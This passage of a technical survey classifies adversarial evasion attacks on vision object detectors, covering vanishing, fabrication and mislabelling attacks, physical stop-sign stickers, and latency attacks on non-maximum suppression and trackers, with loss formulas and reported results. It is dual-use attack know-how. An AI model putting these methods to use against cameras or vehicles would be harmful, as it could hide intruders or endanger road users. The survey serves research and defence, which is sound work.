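# Evasion attacks on vision detectors, classified by effect, perturbation, attacker access and tool origin

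## What does a vision detector do, and what counts as evading it?

A vision detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "car" or "person") and a confidence score. Cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to locate people, vehicles and signs. An evasion attack makes a trained detector fail by changing its input, without altering the model. The change may be faint noise across the whole image or a printed pattern on a jacket. The detector may miss an object or report one that is not there, or the system may become too slow to be useful.

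Research on evasion started with models simpler than detectors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces it to spam filters in 2004, with a forerunner in 1988, and dates the first such attacks on deep image networks to 2013. Those networks were classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, so an attack on them either works or does not. A detector gives many answers at once. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack on it can therefore succeed in several ways: an object goes undetected, its class changes, or its box moves.

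### From pixels to a list of boxes

*You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the first YOLO detector, a network that resizes each image to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. The network predicts two candidate boxes per cell, so every image yields 98 candidates, whatever it shows. Each candidate has four numbers for position and size and a fifth for confidence that the box holds an object, which later papers call objectness. For each cell, the network also predicts the probability of each of 20 classes, assuming an object is present. A box's score for a class is its objectness multiplied by its cell's probability for that class. For example, a box with an objectness of 0.8, in a cell with a car probability of 0.9, gets a car score of 0.72.

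Next, the software drops every box that scores below a confidence threshold, such as 0.5, set by whoever deploys the detector. This removes most of the 98 candidates.

The remaining boxes often include several around the same object, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. Within each class, NMS keeps the box with the highest score and discards every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, then repeats this with the best box still left until there are none to check (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*). For example, if three boxes on one car have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, only the 0.9 box goes into the final list.

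To hide the car, an attacker has to push the score of every candidate box that covers it below the threshold. If a perturbation lowers only the 0.9 box's score, NMS keeps the 0.8 box and the detector still reports the car. Vassilev and colleagues similarly say that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because the perturbation has to work in many boxes of different scales at once.

Detectors differ in how they produce candidates. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. In *Faster R-CNN* (2015), the standard example of a two-stage detector, a region proposal network scans each position in the image to predict where an object of any kind might be, and a second network then classifies each proposal and corrects its box. *Speed/accuracy trade-offs for modern convolutional object detectors* (2016) gives the usual number of proposals as 300. *Rethinking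 Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) notes that the second stage also needs non-maximum suppression (NMS).

Some newer detectors don't need NMS. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, explain that earlier YOLO models need it because their training rewards several predictions for each real object, which helps the network learn but leaves duplicates at run time. Their model trains two output branches together, one that learns many boxes per object and one that learns a single box, and uses only the second after training. DETR, a transformer-based detector, avoids NMS by matching each real object to exactly one prediction. Most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on NMS, according to Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) in *Ultralytics YOLO26*. Their own model has an NMS-free path and keeps the older kind of branch as an option. An attack that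 exploits NMS, for instance by flooding it with candidates to slow the system down, therefore still has many targets, but a YOLO model is no longer necessarily one of them.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Evaluators check a predicted box by comparing it with a box that a person drew around the object. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A prediction commonly counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

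Suppose a true box measures 100 by 100 pixels, and a predicted box of the same size is 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. The IoU is 8,000 / 12,000 = 0.67, which counts as a hit at the 0.5 threshold. If the prediction is 40 pixels off instead, the shared area falls to 6,000, the combined area rises to 14,000, and the IoU is 0.43. Evaluators then count two errors: a false positive, because the predicted box matches no real object, and a false negative, because the real object has no matching box.

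A single displaced box can count as both a false positive and a false negative, although the detector found something in roughly the right place. The same happens when an attack changes "truck" to "car" and leaves the box alone. Whether such an error matters depends on the use. A car that brakes for anything ahead may tolerate a 40-pixel shift that could make a robot arm miss the object it has to grasp. Counts of false positives and false negatives alone therefore do not show what an attacker intended or achieved.

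Falls in mean average precision (mAP), the usual summary score, are also not always comparable between papers. To calculate it, evaluators rank all the predictions for one class by confidence and go down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are hits) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision summarizes this record as one number, and mAP averages that number over the classes, often over several IoU thresholds too. Nguyen and colleagues warn that definitions differ between papers. They reserve mAP for the average over IoU thresholds and write AP@0.5 for the score at a threshold of 0.5.

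A fall in mean average precision (mAP) doesn't show whether objects vanished or phantoms appeared, since both lower the score. mAP also depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, whereas a deployed system reports only the boxes that meet its confidence threshold. If a perturbation halved every confidence score, the ranking and mAP would stay the same, provided the evaluators kept the low-scoring boxes, but a camera with its threshold at 0.5 would report almost nothing. For an attack meant to hide objects, the false negative rate at the threshold in actual use (missed objects divided by all real objects) is therefore more informative than mAP.

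These numbers need to be compared with results on the clean image, because detectors make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. The first YOLO, for example, reached 63.4% mAP on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test set. A miss counts as evasion only if the detector would have found the object without the attacker's change.

### How large a change, and how to find it

An attacked image can be written as x′ = x + δ, where x is the original image and δ, the adversarial perturbation, is a list of changes to its pixel values. To keep δ small, attackers set a limit on its size, called the perturbation budget ε. The most common measure of size is the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single value. With ε = 8/255, each value may rise or fall by at most 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, about 3% of the range. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it reflects the total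 amount of change.

Two changes with nearly the same L2 norm can have very different L∞ norms. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds about 1.23 million values. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of 0.03 and an L2 norm of 34.8. Turning only a black square of 20 by 20 pixels white gives almost the same L2 norm, 34.6, but an L∞ norm of 1, the largest possible. A person might overlook the first change but would almost certainly notice the second. This is why an L∞ limit suits noise spread over the image, while work on patches usually restricts the area and lets the pixels inside take any value. Neither norm directly measures how visible a change is. Winter and colleagues report LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look to people, alongside L2.

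Finding a harmful δ within the budget is an optimisation problem, and the basic method for it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. Starting from the original image or a random point near it, PGD repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

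In the formula, L is the loss, which measures how far the output of a model with weights θ for the current image xₜ is from the right answer y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss. Training uses the same kind of calculation to reduce the loss by adjusting the weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, not its size, so every pixel value moves up or down by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest limit.

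Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing up. The value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection puts it back at 108. If the gradient later reverses because the other pixels have changed, the value comes down again.

PGD can correct course, unlike the older fast gradient sign method, which takes one step of size ε and stops. Mądry and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, using a classifier they had trained to resist attack. The classifier labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. One step reduced this to 56.1%, and 20 steps of PGD with the same budget of 8 levels reduced it to 45.8%. A defence tested only against the one-step method will therefore look better than it is. The group also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single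 images and found that the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. It is unclear whether these findings from classifiers of small images carry over to detectors, because a detector's loss has more parts.

Winter and colleagues break the typical detector loss into a classification term, a localisation term for the box coordinates and an objectness term. Raising the sum of these terms causes errors of no particular kind, so an attacker who wants a specific failure writes a different objective, such as one that grows as the objectness scores fall, and runs the same PGD loop on it. PGD needs the gradient in both cases, and therefore the model's weights. An attacker without the weights can compute the perturbation on their own surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target.

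### What evasion leaves out

Evasion happens after training. In a poisoning attack, the adversary inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something wrong. Weight tampering changes the parameters directly, for example when a supplier delivers a doctored model; Vassilev and colleagues classify this as "model poisoning". A checksum of the model file can expose tampering that happens after the file leaves its developer, but it can't detect evasion, because evasion doesn't change the file.

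Backdoor attacks come closest to the boundary of what counts as evasion. The attacker adds a pattern, such as a small patch, to some training images, gives those images a false label, and later shows the same pattern to the trained model. According to NIST, these are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. A backdoor trigger and an adversarial patch may look alike. The trigger works because the model learned to respond to it from the altered images, so it should have little effect on a copy trained on clean data, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a weakness left by ordinary training.

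Evasion does not require optimisation, either. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, and none seemed to have used gradients. This report defines evasion more broadly than NIST, which classes attacks that slow a detector as availability attacks and reserves "evasion" for those that cause wrong predictions. This report includes both because both work through the input image and leave the model unchanged.

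### Four questions

This report classifies attacks by four properties. The first is the effect the attacker wants, such as missed objects, false objects or a slow system. The second is the form of the perturbation, which can be a change computed for one image, a universal mask added to every image, or a physical patch in the scene. The third is whether the attacker can access the weights, only the outputs, or neither. The fourth is where the tools come from. This is a working scheme built from categories already in use. Nguyen and colleagues and Winter and colleagues both sort attacks by outcome, form and the attacker's knowledge. Neither taxonomy has an axis for the origin of tools, although Nguyen's group marks which methods have public code.

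The next two sections cover the effects of attacks, first missed and false objects, then slowdown. Later sections cover universal masks and physical patches, followed by attacker access and tool origin. The rest of the report covers cases where the categories overlap or fail, defences against each kind of attack, and open questions.

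## How can an attack make a detector miss real objects or report false ones?

An attacker chooses which error to cause by setting the objective used to optimise the perturbation. The perturbation can hide an object by lowering the objectness or class scores of every candidate box that covers it, or invent one by raising those scores where there is no object. Both attacks can use the same detector, gradients and pixel budget, and in the simplest case their objectives differ only in sign.

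### One loss, two directions

The clearest example is a family of attacks called TOG (targeted objectness gradient), which Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, tested on three kinds of detector. TOG starts from the loss that a detector minimises in training:

L = L_obj + L_bbox + L_class

These are the objectness, localisation and classification terms described earlier. Each compares the detector's output with a list of objects. In training, this is the list of boxes that people drew. An attacker can supply any list, including an empty one, written ∅.

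In the common form that Winter and colleagues give, the objectness loss for an empty list is −Σ log(1 − ôᵢ), where ôᵢ is the objectness of candidate i. A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the sum, and one with 0.1 adds only 0.11. The loss is therefore small when the detector sees nothing and large when it sees objects everywhere. TOG's vanishing attack moves the image down this slope and its fabrication attack moves it up:

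vanishing: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign( ∇L_obj(xₜ, ∅) ) )

fabrication: xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L_obj(xₜ, ∅) ) )

The rest of the attack is the PGD loop described earlier. The attacker doesn't choose where the phantoms appear or which class they get, because this loss treats all candidates alike and doesn't depend on class.

To make a detector mislabel objects, the attacker takes its output on the clean image, keeps the boxes and replaces some labels, for example "stop sign" with "umbrella". The attack changes the image to lower the full loss measured against this false list. The objectness and box terms hold the boxes in place while the class term changes the label. An untargeted version changes the image to raise the full loss measured against the correct list, and its effect is hard to predict. In four sample images attacked on Faster R-CNN, it made the detector fill three with phantom objects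 and miss two cats in the fourth.

Chow and colleagues attacked five models trained on PASCAL VOC (two versions of YOLOv3, two of SSD and one Faster R-CNN) and one YOLOv3 trained on COCO. They used the full test sets, with 4,952 images for PASCAL VOC and 5,000 for COCO, and capped the perturbation at 0.031, or about 8/255. Producing and testing each targeted example took 0.36 to 1.68 seconds. The table gives mAP on PASCAL VOC for three of the models.

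| Attack | Loss and list | Step | YOLOv3 (Darknet53) | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.43% | 79.83% | 67.37% |
| Untargeted | full loss, correct list | up | 0.56% | 0.74% | 2.64% |
| Vanishing | objectness, empty list | down | 0.32% | 6.23% | 0.14% |
| Fabrication | objectness, empty list | up | 0.25% | 0.50% | 1.24% |
| Mislabelling, likeliest wrong class | full loss, relabelled list | down | 3.15% | 2.53% | 2.14% |
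| Mislabelling, least likely class | full loss, relabelled list | down | 2.80% | 1.20% | 1.44% |

These near-zero figures are probably a best case for the attacker. When Winter and colleagues re-ran TOG on its own implementation of YOLOv3, mAP was 17.22% under the vanishing attack and 37.09% under the fabrication attack. The clean mAP also differed, at 78.72%, so the two set-ups were not identical. The attacks in the table compute a new perturbation for every image, though TOG also has a universal version.

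### Boxes too small to merge

TOG's fabrication attack produces false positives by raising objectness scores, without controlling the sizes of the boxes. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) produces them by shrinking the boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes only overlapping boxes, so it keeps all of them once they are too small to touch.

Suppose a detector produces two candidate boxes on one car, each 100 by 100 pixels, with centres 20 pixels apart. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the higher-scoring one. If an attack shrinks both to 10 by 10 pixels around the same centres, their IoU is 0 and the detector reports two cars.

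For each box in the classes under attack, Daedalus minimises

(s − 1)² + (w·h / (W·H))²

where s is the box's score (objectness times its highest class probability), w and h are its width and height, and W and H are those of the image. The first part pushes the score towards 1, so that the box passes the confidence threshold. The second pushes the area towards zero.

Wang and colleagues also tried minimising the overlaps between candidates directly. This was slower because YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidates per image, which makes about 57 million pairs. In a comparison on ten images, the pairwise version took 2,376 seconds per image, against 1,337 for the version above. When the attacker required a 70% cut in the loss, the pairwise version succeeded on 20% of the images and the simpler version on 70%.

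Daedalus minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times the loss, and searches for a good constant, whereas TOG has a fixed perturbation budget. Demanding a larger cut in the loss therefore makes Daedalus's perturbation bigger. By the group's L2 measure, the average distortion rose from about 345 for a 50% cut to about 14,400 for a 90% cut.

On YOLOv3 with COCO images, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false even at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9% were false at stronger ones. mAP fell from 45–59% to 0–17.8%. Changing the NMS threshold made little difference, as did using soft-NMS, which lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting them. The samples were small, with ten images at each strength and 100 at two of them, so the results are stronger evidence that the mechanism works than for the exact 99.9% rate.

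Daedalus is designed to create false positives, but it also causes misses under the usual scoring. A 10-by-10 box inside a car's true 100-by-100 box has an IoU of 0.01, so evaluators count the car as missed even though several boxes lie on top of it. The attack relies on NMS, which the newer detectors described earlier can work without. In detectors that use NMS, the extra boxes may also slow the system down.

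### Stop signs that vanish and stop signs that appear

TOG and the main Daedalus tests change a digital image directly. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues used printed paper to make a detector miss real objects and report false ones. They attacked YOLO v2, which divides the image into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each, or 1,805 in all.

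In the disappearance attack, the attacker minimises a loss equal to the highest stop-sign probability in any of those boxes. Each step lowers the probability of whichever box scores highest at that point, until no box exceeds the threshold. The group also moved and rotated the sign at random during optimisation, because their first perturbations failed as soon as the sign changed position in the image.

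Researchers tried to hide a stop sign from YOLO v2 with either a full-size poster covering the sign or a pair of rectangular stickers placed on a real sign. Each video started 30 feet (about 9 metres) away and ended when the sign had left the frame. Indoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 202 of 236 frames with the poster (85.6%) and 210 of 247 with the stickers (85.0%). Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5% of frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. They also ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the perturbations. It missed the sign with the poster in 85.9% of frames indoors and 40.2% outdoors, and with the stickers in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

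The two detectors were tested with different score thresholds. YOLO v2 reported anything that scored above 0.1, while Faster R-CNN had a threshold of 0.8, so a sign it recognised with a score of 0.7 counted as missed. The paper also gives no frame count for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. Some of the misses, especially outdoors and at a distance, may therefore not have been caused by the attack.

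The creation attack first raises a box's objectness above 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Once that probability passes 0.5, the product of the two scores exceeds 0.1 and YOLO v2 reports a stop sign. Unlike TOG's fabrication attack, this one lets the attacker pick the class, and the sticker determines where the false object appears. With several copies of a sticker on an office wall and a cupboard, filmed from within 10 feet, YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. Eykholt and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they spent much less time on this attack than on their other attack. The creation attack was also more sensitive to the sticker's size, its surroundings and camera movement.

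People might notice an odd sticker even if they would not mistake it for a stop sign. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) looked for false positives that resemble ordinary company logos. They used an existing generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that here turns a list of random numbers into an image of a logo. They pasted the logo into a scene and adjusted the numbers by gradient descent until a traffic-sign detector reported a sign. A second term in the loss kept the numbers close to the distribution on which the GAN was trained, because the logos looked artificial without it. A perturbation budget ε does not apply to this attack because there is no clean original to measure against.

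Within 2,000 steps, the search succeeded in 67% and 76% of attempts against two versions of Faster R-CNN, but in only 5% against an SSD model. The SSD model was also much worse at finding real signs (61.64% mAP, against 95.08% and 90.62%), so its resistance to false detections may not be a strength. The group then printed nine logos at 20 by 20 centimetres and photographed them from six positions. The Faster R-CNN models reported many of them as traffic signs, often with 99% confidence. In a small but useful control, no detector reported either of two ordinary logos as a sign from any position.

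### Right object, wrong label or wrong place

When a detector mislabels an object, it misses the object's real class and falsely reports another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a physical case called ShapeShifter, in which Faster R-CNN reported an altered stop sign as a person with high confidence. A car relying on this output would miss the instruction to stop, but might still brake for the supposed pedestrian.

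Papers count this error differently. Chow and colleagues consider an object vanished only if no box of any class covers its original location, so the stop sign that became a person does not count. Kotuliak and colleagues include misclassified objects in their definition of false-negative attacks, so the same output would count as a success.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label. When Chow and colleagues aimed for the least likely class, fewer than 80% of the objects took that label, but close to 100% lost their correct one on all five VOC detectors. The lower figure applies if the attacker needs a stop sign to be labeled an umbrella, and the higher if any label other than stop sign will do.

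A mislocalisation attack shifts the predicted box but leaves the label correct. Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which finds candidate boxes that fit an object badly and raises their confidence until they outrank the good ones. NMS then discards the good boxes as duplicates. Suppose a car's true box is 100 pixels wide, and two candidates of the same size are 15 and 40 pixels too far to the right. The candidates overlap each other with an IoU of 0.6, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only the one with the higher score. Normally that is the better candidate, but if the attack raises the worse one's score enough, NMS keeps the worse one instead. Its IoU with the true box is only 0.43, so evaluators count a miss and a false positive.

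ShiftAttack's success rate counts an object only if no correct box remains and a false-positive box with the right label still overlaps it enough. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021), which presents a patch designed to escape patch detectors, uses a looser rule that counts a box-shift attack as successful if the best box of the correct class has an IoU below 0.5. An attack that removes the box also meets this rule, and some of the patches in the paper's comparison succeeded this way. *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours* (2023) treats vanishing, mislabelling and box shift as separate tasks, and measures box shift by how far the IoU falls.

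### Which numbers reveal the effect

Missed objects and false detections both lower mAP, so mAP barely distinguishes TOG's vanishing and fabrication attacks. On YOLOv3, it was 0.32% under vanishing and 0.25% under fabrication, although the first output was almost empty and the second was full of false detections. Counting the reported objects does distinguish the attacks. In tests by Chow and colleagues, the count fell under vanishing at every confidence threshold, rose sharply under fabrication and hardly changed under mislabelling.

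mAP can even fail to register a fabrication attack. Suppose a detector finds all ten cars in a test set with a confidence of 0.9, and an attack adds 1,000 phantom cars at 0.6. Average precision goes down the list in order of confidence, and it has already reached full recall with perfect precision before the first phantom appears. The score stays at 100%, while a system with its threshold at 0.5 reports 1,010 cars.

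Chow and colleagues use a separate success rate for each effect. Their vanishing rate is the share of objects detected in the clean images that no box covers after the attack. Their fabrication rate is the share of images in which the number of detections rises. The fabrication rate is crude, because one extra box counts as much as a thousand, and an attack that replaces three real objects with three false ones doesn't count. The false-positive rate in Daedalus is the share of reported boxes that are wrong, so it does count such replacements, but it is the same for one false box out of two as for 500 out of 1,000.

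Winter and colleagues propose two measures for all attacks. AP_loc is average precision with all classes merged into one, so a wrong label does not affect it. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of real objects that the detector both finds and labels correctly. In their tests on YOLOv3, the mislabelling attack EBAD lowered CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by only 19.5%, both relative to the clean score, which is the contrast the measures are meant to show. A vanished object also lowers CSR, because the denominator includes every real object, although the group describes CSR as independent of localisation failures. A drop in CSR therefore indicates mislabelling only when AP_loc does not fall much.

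The two measures together still cannot distinguish missed objects from phantom detections, because both can lower AP_loc. Four counts taken at the confidence threshold in use would distinguish them better. The table lists these counts and the change to expect in each measure if an attack has only one effect.

| Effect | AP_loc | CSR | Count that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | falls | falls | real objects with no box near them |
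| Fabrication | falls if phantoms rank high | roughly unchanged | boxes per image that match no object |
| Mislabelling | roughly unchanged | falls | well-placed boxes with the wrong class |
| Mislocalisation | falls | falls | boxes with the right class but too little overlap |

Such counts also show whether an attack had the effect the attacker intended. Chow and colleagues present an image in which a mislabelling attack computed on one SSD model made another report phantom objects, so the attack was mislabelling by intent but fabrication by result.

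### What a miss and a false alarm cost

These studies measure detection errors but not their consequences. Wang and colleagues write that dense false positives could be fatal for autonomous vehicles and surveillance systems, but they did not measure the harm in either. Eykholt and colleagues tested the detector on its own and say it is an open question whether such attacks would compromise a whole control system.

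In surveillance, both false negatives and false positives can help an intruder go unnoticed. If a camera misses an intruder, no alert goes out and possibly nobody ever learns of it. A single false alarm seems less harmful, since it takes up only a few minutes of a guard's time. But an attacker can trigger many, and guards who get hundreds of false alarms in a night may start to ignore alerts or switch them off, so they may miss the next real intruder.

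In driving, both kinds of error can be dangerous. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction without slowing, and one that detects a sign that isn't there may brake hard when the driver behind doesn't expect it. The harm depends on speed and traffic, so a false detection on a motorway could be worse than a missed sign at an empty crossing.

The harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss should influence the confidence threshold, which affects which attack is easier. If a detection has probability p of being real, acting on it is worthwhile on average when p is greater than F / (F + M), where F is the harm from a false alarm and M the harm from a miss. The threshold is 0.5 if the two are equally harmful and 0.01 if a miss is 99 times as harmful. This assumes that the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, which they often are not. With a threshold of 0.01, an attacker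 who wants to hide an object has to push the score of every candidate box for it below 0.01, while one who wants to create a phantom object has to raise only a single box's score above 0.01. Tuning a system to avoid misses therefore makes false positives easier to cause.

The rule for combining video frames also trades missed objects against false ones. Eykholt and colleagues expect a real system to follow the majority of its predictions. Under that rule their outdoor poster works, since YOLO v2 missed the sign in 156 of 215 frames. If one detection were enough, the other 59 frames would still reveal the sign. But the system would also accept the false stop signs on the office wall, including those in the weakest video, which a majority rule would have rejected.

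## How can an attack slow a detection system down?

One kind of denial-of-service attack floods guards with false alarms until they ignore their screens. The detector runs at its normal speed, but neither people nor planning software can use its output. Another kind uses up the system's computing time, so that results arrive too late to act on. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves about 33 milliseconds (ms) to process each frame. If the system needs 60 ms, it has to skip frames or fall increasingly behind.

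Latency attacks, also called sponge attacks, increase a detection system's computing time. They usually do this by filling the image with phantom objects, so they often cause false alarms as well.

### Why some images take longer than others

Most of a detector's computation doesn't depend on what the image shows. The network does the same multiplications for an empty road as for a crowded street if the images are the same size. Some hardware saves time by skipping multiplications by zero, and an older kind of latency attack uses inputs that leave few zeros to skip. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) tried this on YOLO without success, because most of the network's intermediate values are non-zero even for ordinary images.

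NMS is the exception, since the amount of computation it needs depends on how many candidate boxes pass the confidence threshold. It compares boxes in pairs, and n boxes form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 boxes make 4,950 pairs and 5,000 boxes make about 12.5 million. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) likewise find in *Overload* that the computation grows with the square of the number of candidates. Shapira's group describes the worst case as factorial, but this looks like a mistake, because even if each round of NMS removes only one box, the comparisons add up to (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2.

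Ordinary images produce too few candidates for this to matter, because fixed overheads take up most of the time. One attacked image in the Overload tests sent 4,098 candidates to NMS and took 18.7 ms, only slightly more than the usual 16.4 ms. An attacker therefore needs many thousands of phantoms. YOLOv5 produces 25,200 candidates for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, so no attack can create more than about 318 million pairs at that size.

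### A mask that adds phantom cars

Phantom Sponges is a universal mask that makes YOLO send thousands of phantom boxes to NMS. Shapira and colleagues optimised it with PGD over 1,500 driving images, using a loss with three terms:

- The max-objects term adds up how far each candidate's score lies below the confidence threshold of 0.25. A candidate that has passed the threshold no longer counts, so the optimisation lifts more candidates just over it instead of making a few of them very confident.
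- The area term shrinks the boxes, as Daedalus does, so that NMS deletes fewer of them in each round.
- The IoU term keeps the real detections in place. For each object found in the clean image, it measures how well the best box in the attacked image still overlaps it. An operator who still sees boxes around the real cars may take longer to notice the attack.

All the phantoms belong to one class, "car", because the standard form of NMS compares only boxes of the same class. Ten thousand boxes form about 50 million same-class pairs if they all belong to one class, but only about 0.6 million if they are spread evenly over 80 classes. The choice of class made little difference in a newer implementation that handles all classes in one pass.

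The group found that a mask could slow NMS a lot or preserve most of the real detections, but not both. On clean images, about 80 candidates reached NMS, which took 2.2 ms. A mask with an L2 budget of 30 raised this to 9,000 candidates and 13 ms, and YOLOv5 still found 77% of the objects it had found on the clean images. A mask with a budget of 70 and no IoU term produced 19,200 candidates and 37.1 ms, but YOLOv5 found only 18% of those objects. Random noise of the same size did not slow NMS.

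The best-known result comes from the stronger mask, which raised the average time per frame on 15 driving videos from 24.7 to 62.2 ms and reduced the rate from about 40 frames per second to 16. The hardware was modest, an NVIDIA Quadro T1000 graphics processor (GPU) and an Intel Core i7. The slower time is 2.5 times the original, an increase of about 150%, although the paper reports a 251% increase. The mask that preserved 77% of the objects made inference only 45% slower.

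### How many boxes enter, and how many survive

Shrinking the boxes may not be worth the effort. Chen and colleagues model the running time of NMS as

T = s(C² + B·C)

where C is the number of candidates that enter, B is the number of boxes that survive, and s depends on the hardware. If all the boxes survive, B equals C and the time is 2sC², only twice what it would be if almost none survived. Doubling the number of candidates makes NMS about four times slower.

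The group checked this on attacked images by changing the overlap threshold in NMS. As the median share of boxes that survived rose from about 3% to 100%, the median time for YOLOv5s rose only from 200 to 245 ms. This fits the finding by Shapira's group that their area term slowed NMS somewhat when the number of candidates stayed about the same.

Overload therefore raises confidence scores and ignores box sizes. It computes a new perturbation for each image, dividing the image into a grid and concentrating on cells with room for more phantoms. On an NVIDIA V100, it produced 16 attacked images in about 3 minutes, while Daedalus needed about 145 minutes for 10.

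On a Jetson NX, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, the attack raised the median time for YOLOv5s from 16.4 to 217.8 ms over 1,000 COCO images. Over 90% of the attacked images produced more than 20,000 candidates for NMS. Even when only a quarter of the images in a stream were adversarial, the average time rose from 23 to 81 ms.

The slowdown depended heavily on the hardware. With only adversarial images in the stream, the time rose 10 times on the Jetson (23 to 230 ms), 5.6 times on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti (11 to 62 ms) and 3.4 times on an A100 (16 to 54 ms). The A100 would still miss a 33 ms deadline. Anyone who checks the output can easily notice the attack, because mAP fell below 0.001.

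### Slowing the tracker

Many systems cap the number of boxes a detector may report per frame, which limits how much work an attacker can create at that stage. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang et al., 2023) avoids this limit by attacking the next stage, the multi-object tracker, which follows each object from frame to frame.

The tracker predicts where each known object should be and compares those predictions with the new detections. With M tracks and N detections, it makes M × N comparisons. It starts a new track for each unmatched detection and keeps each unmatched track in memory for a number of frames, in case something has briefly hidden the object.

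SlowTrack uses this memory to build up false tracks. Suppose the detector can report up to 100 boxes per frame and the tracker keeps lost tracks for 30 frames. An attacker could in theory build up 100 × 30 = 3,000 tracks, so the tracker would make 300,000 comparisons per frame. A street scene with 20 tracks and 20 detections needs 400.

The attack divides the image into regions. It creates phantoms in one region for enough consecutive frames that the tracker accepts them as objects, then starts new tracks with phantoms in another region. Before the old tracks expire, it makes the earlier phantoms reappear, which resets those tracks' time limit. The loss has terms that raise the phantoms' scores, shrink their boxes if the detector uses NMS, and place returning phantoms close enough to their old tracks to match. Ma's group assumes the attacker has white-box access to the detector but not to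 the tracker's exact settings, although the region-scheduling algorithm uses two of those settings as inputs.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports that SlowTrack made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower on average and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times slower. The survey also reports a later test on a Jetson AGX Orin with the detector YOLOX-S and the tracker ByteTrack. The average number of tracks in memory rose from 20.5 to 1,677.7, and tracking time rose from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. This slowdown, about 43 times, is much smaller than 453.8 times, but the tracking time is still well over a 33 ms deadline. Tracking accuracy also fell from 57.19 to 1.08 on a standard score, so the attack would be hard to hide from a system that monitored its own output.

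### Detectors without NMS

An attack on NMS can't slow down a detector that doesn't use it. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether using such a detector makes the whole system safe from latency attacks. They attacked YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which evaluate 8,400 candidates per image at 640 by 640 pixels, and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector that always evaluates 300. The detectors' running time stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 times normal, but the trackers that process their output slowed down because they received more detections.

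The TrackFlood objective rewards a large number of detections and a wide spread between them. A plain count of the detections above the threshold is no use to PGD, because it doesn't change when a score rises from 0.05 to 0.24, so the gradient is zero. The flood term replaces it with a smooth count:

flood = Σ σ(50 · (cᵢ − 0.25))

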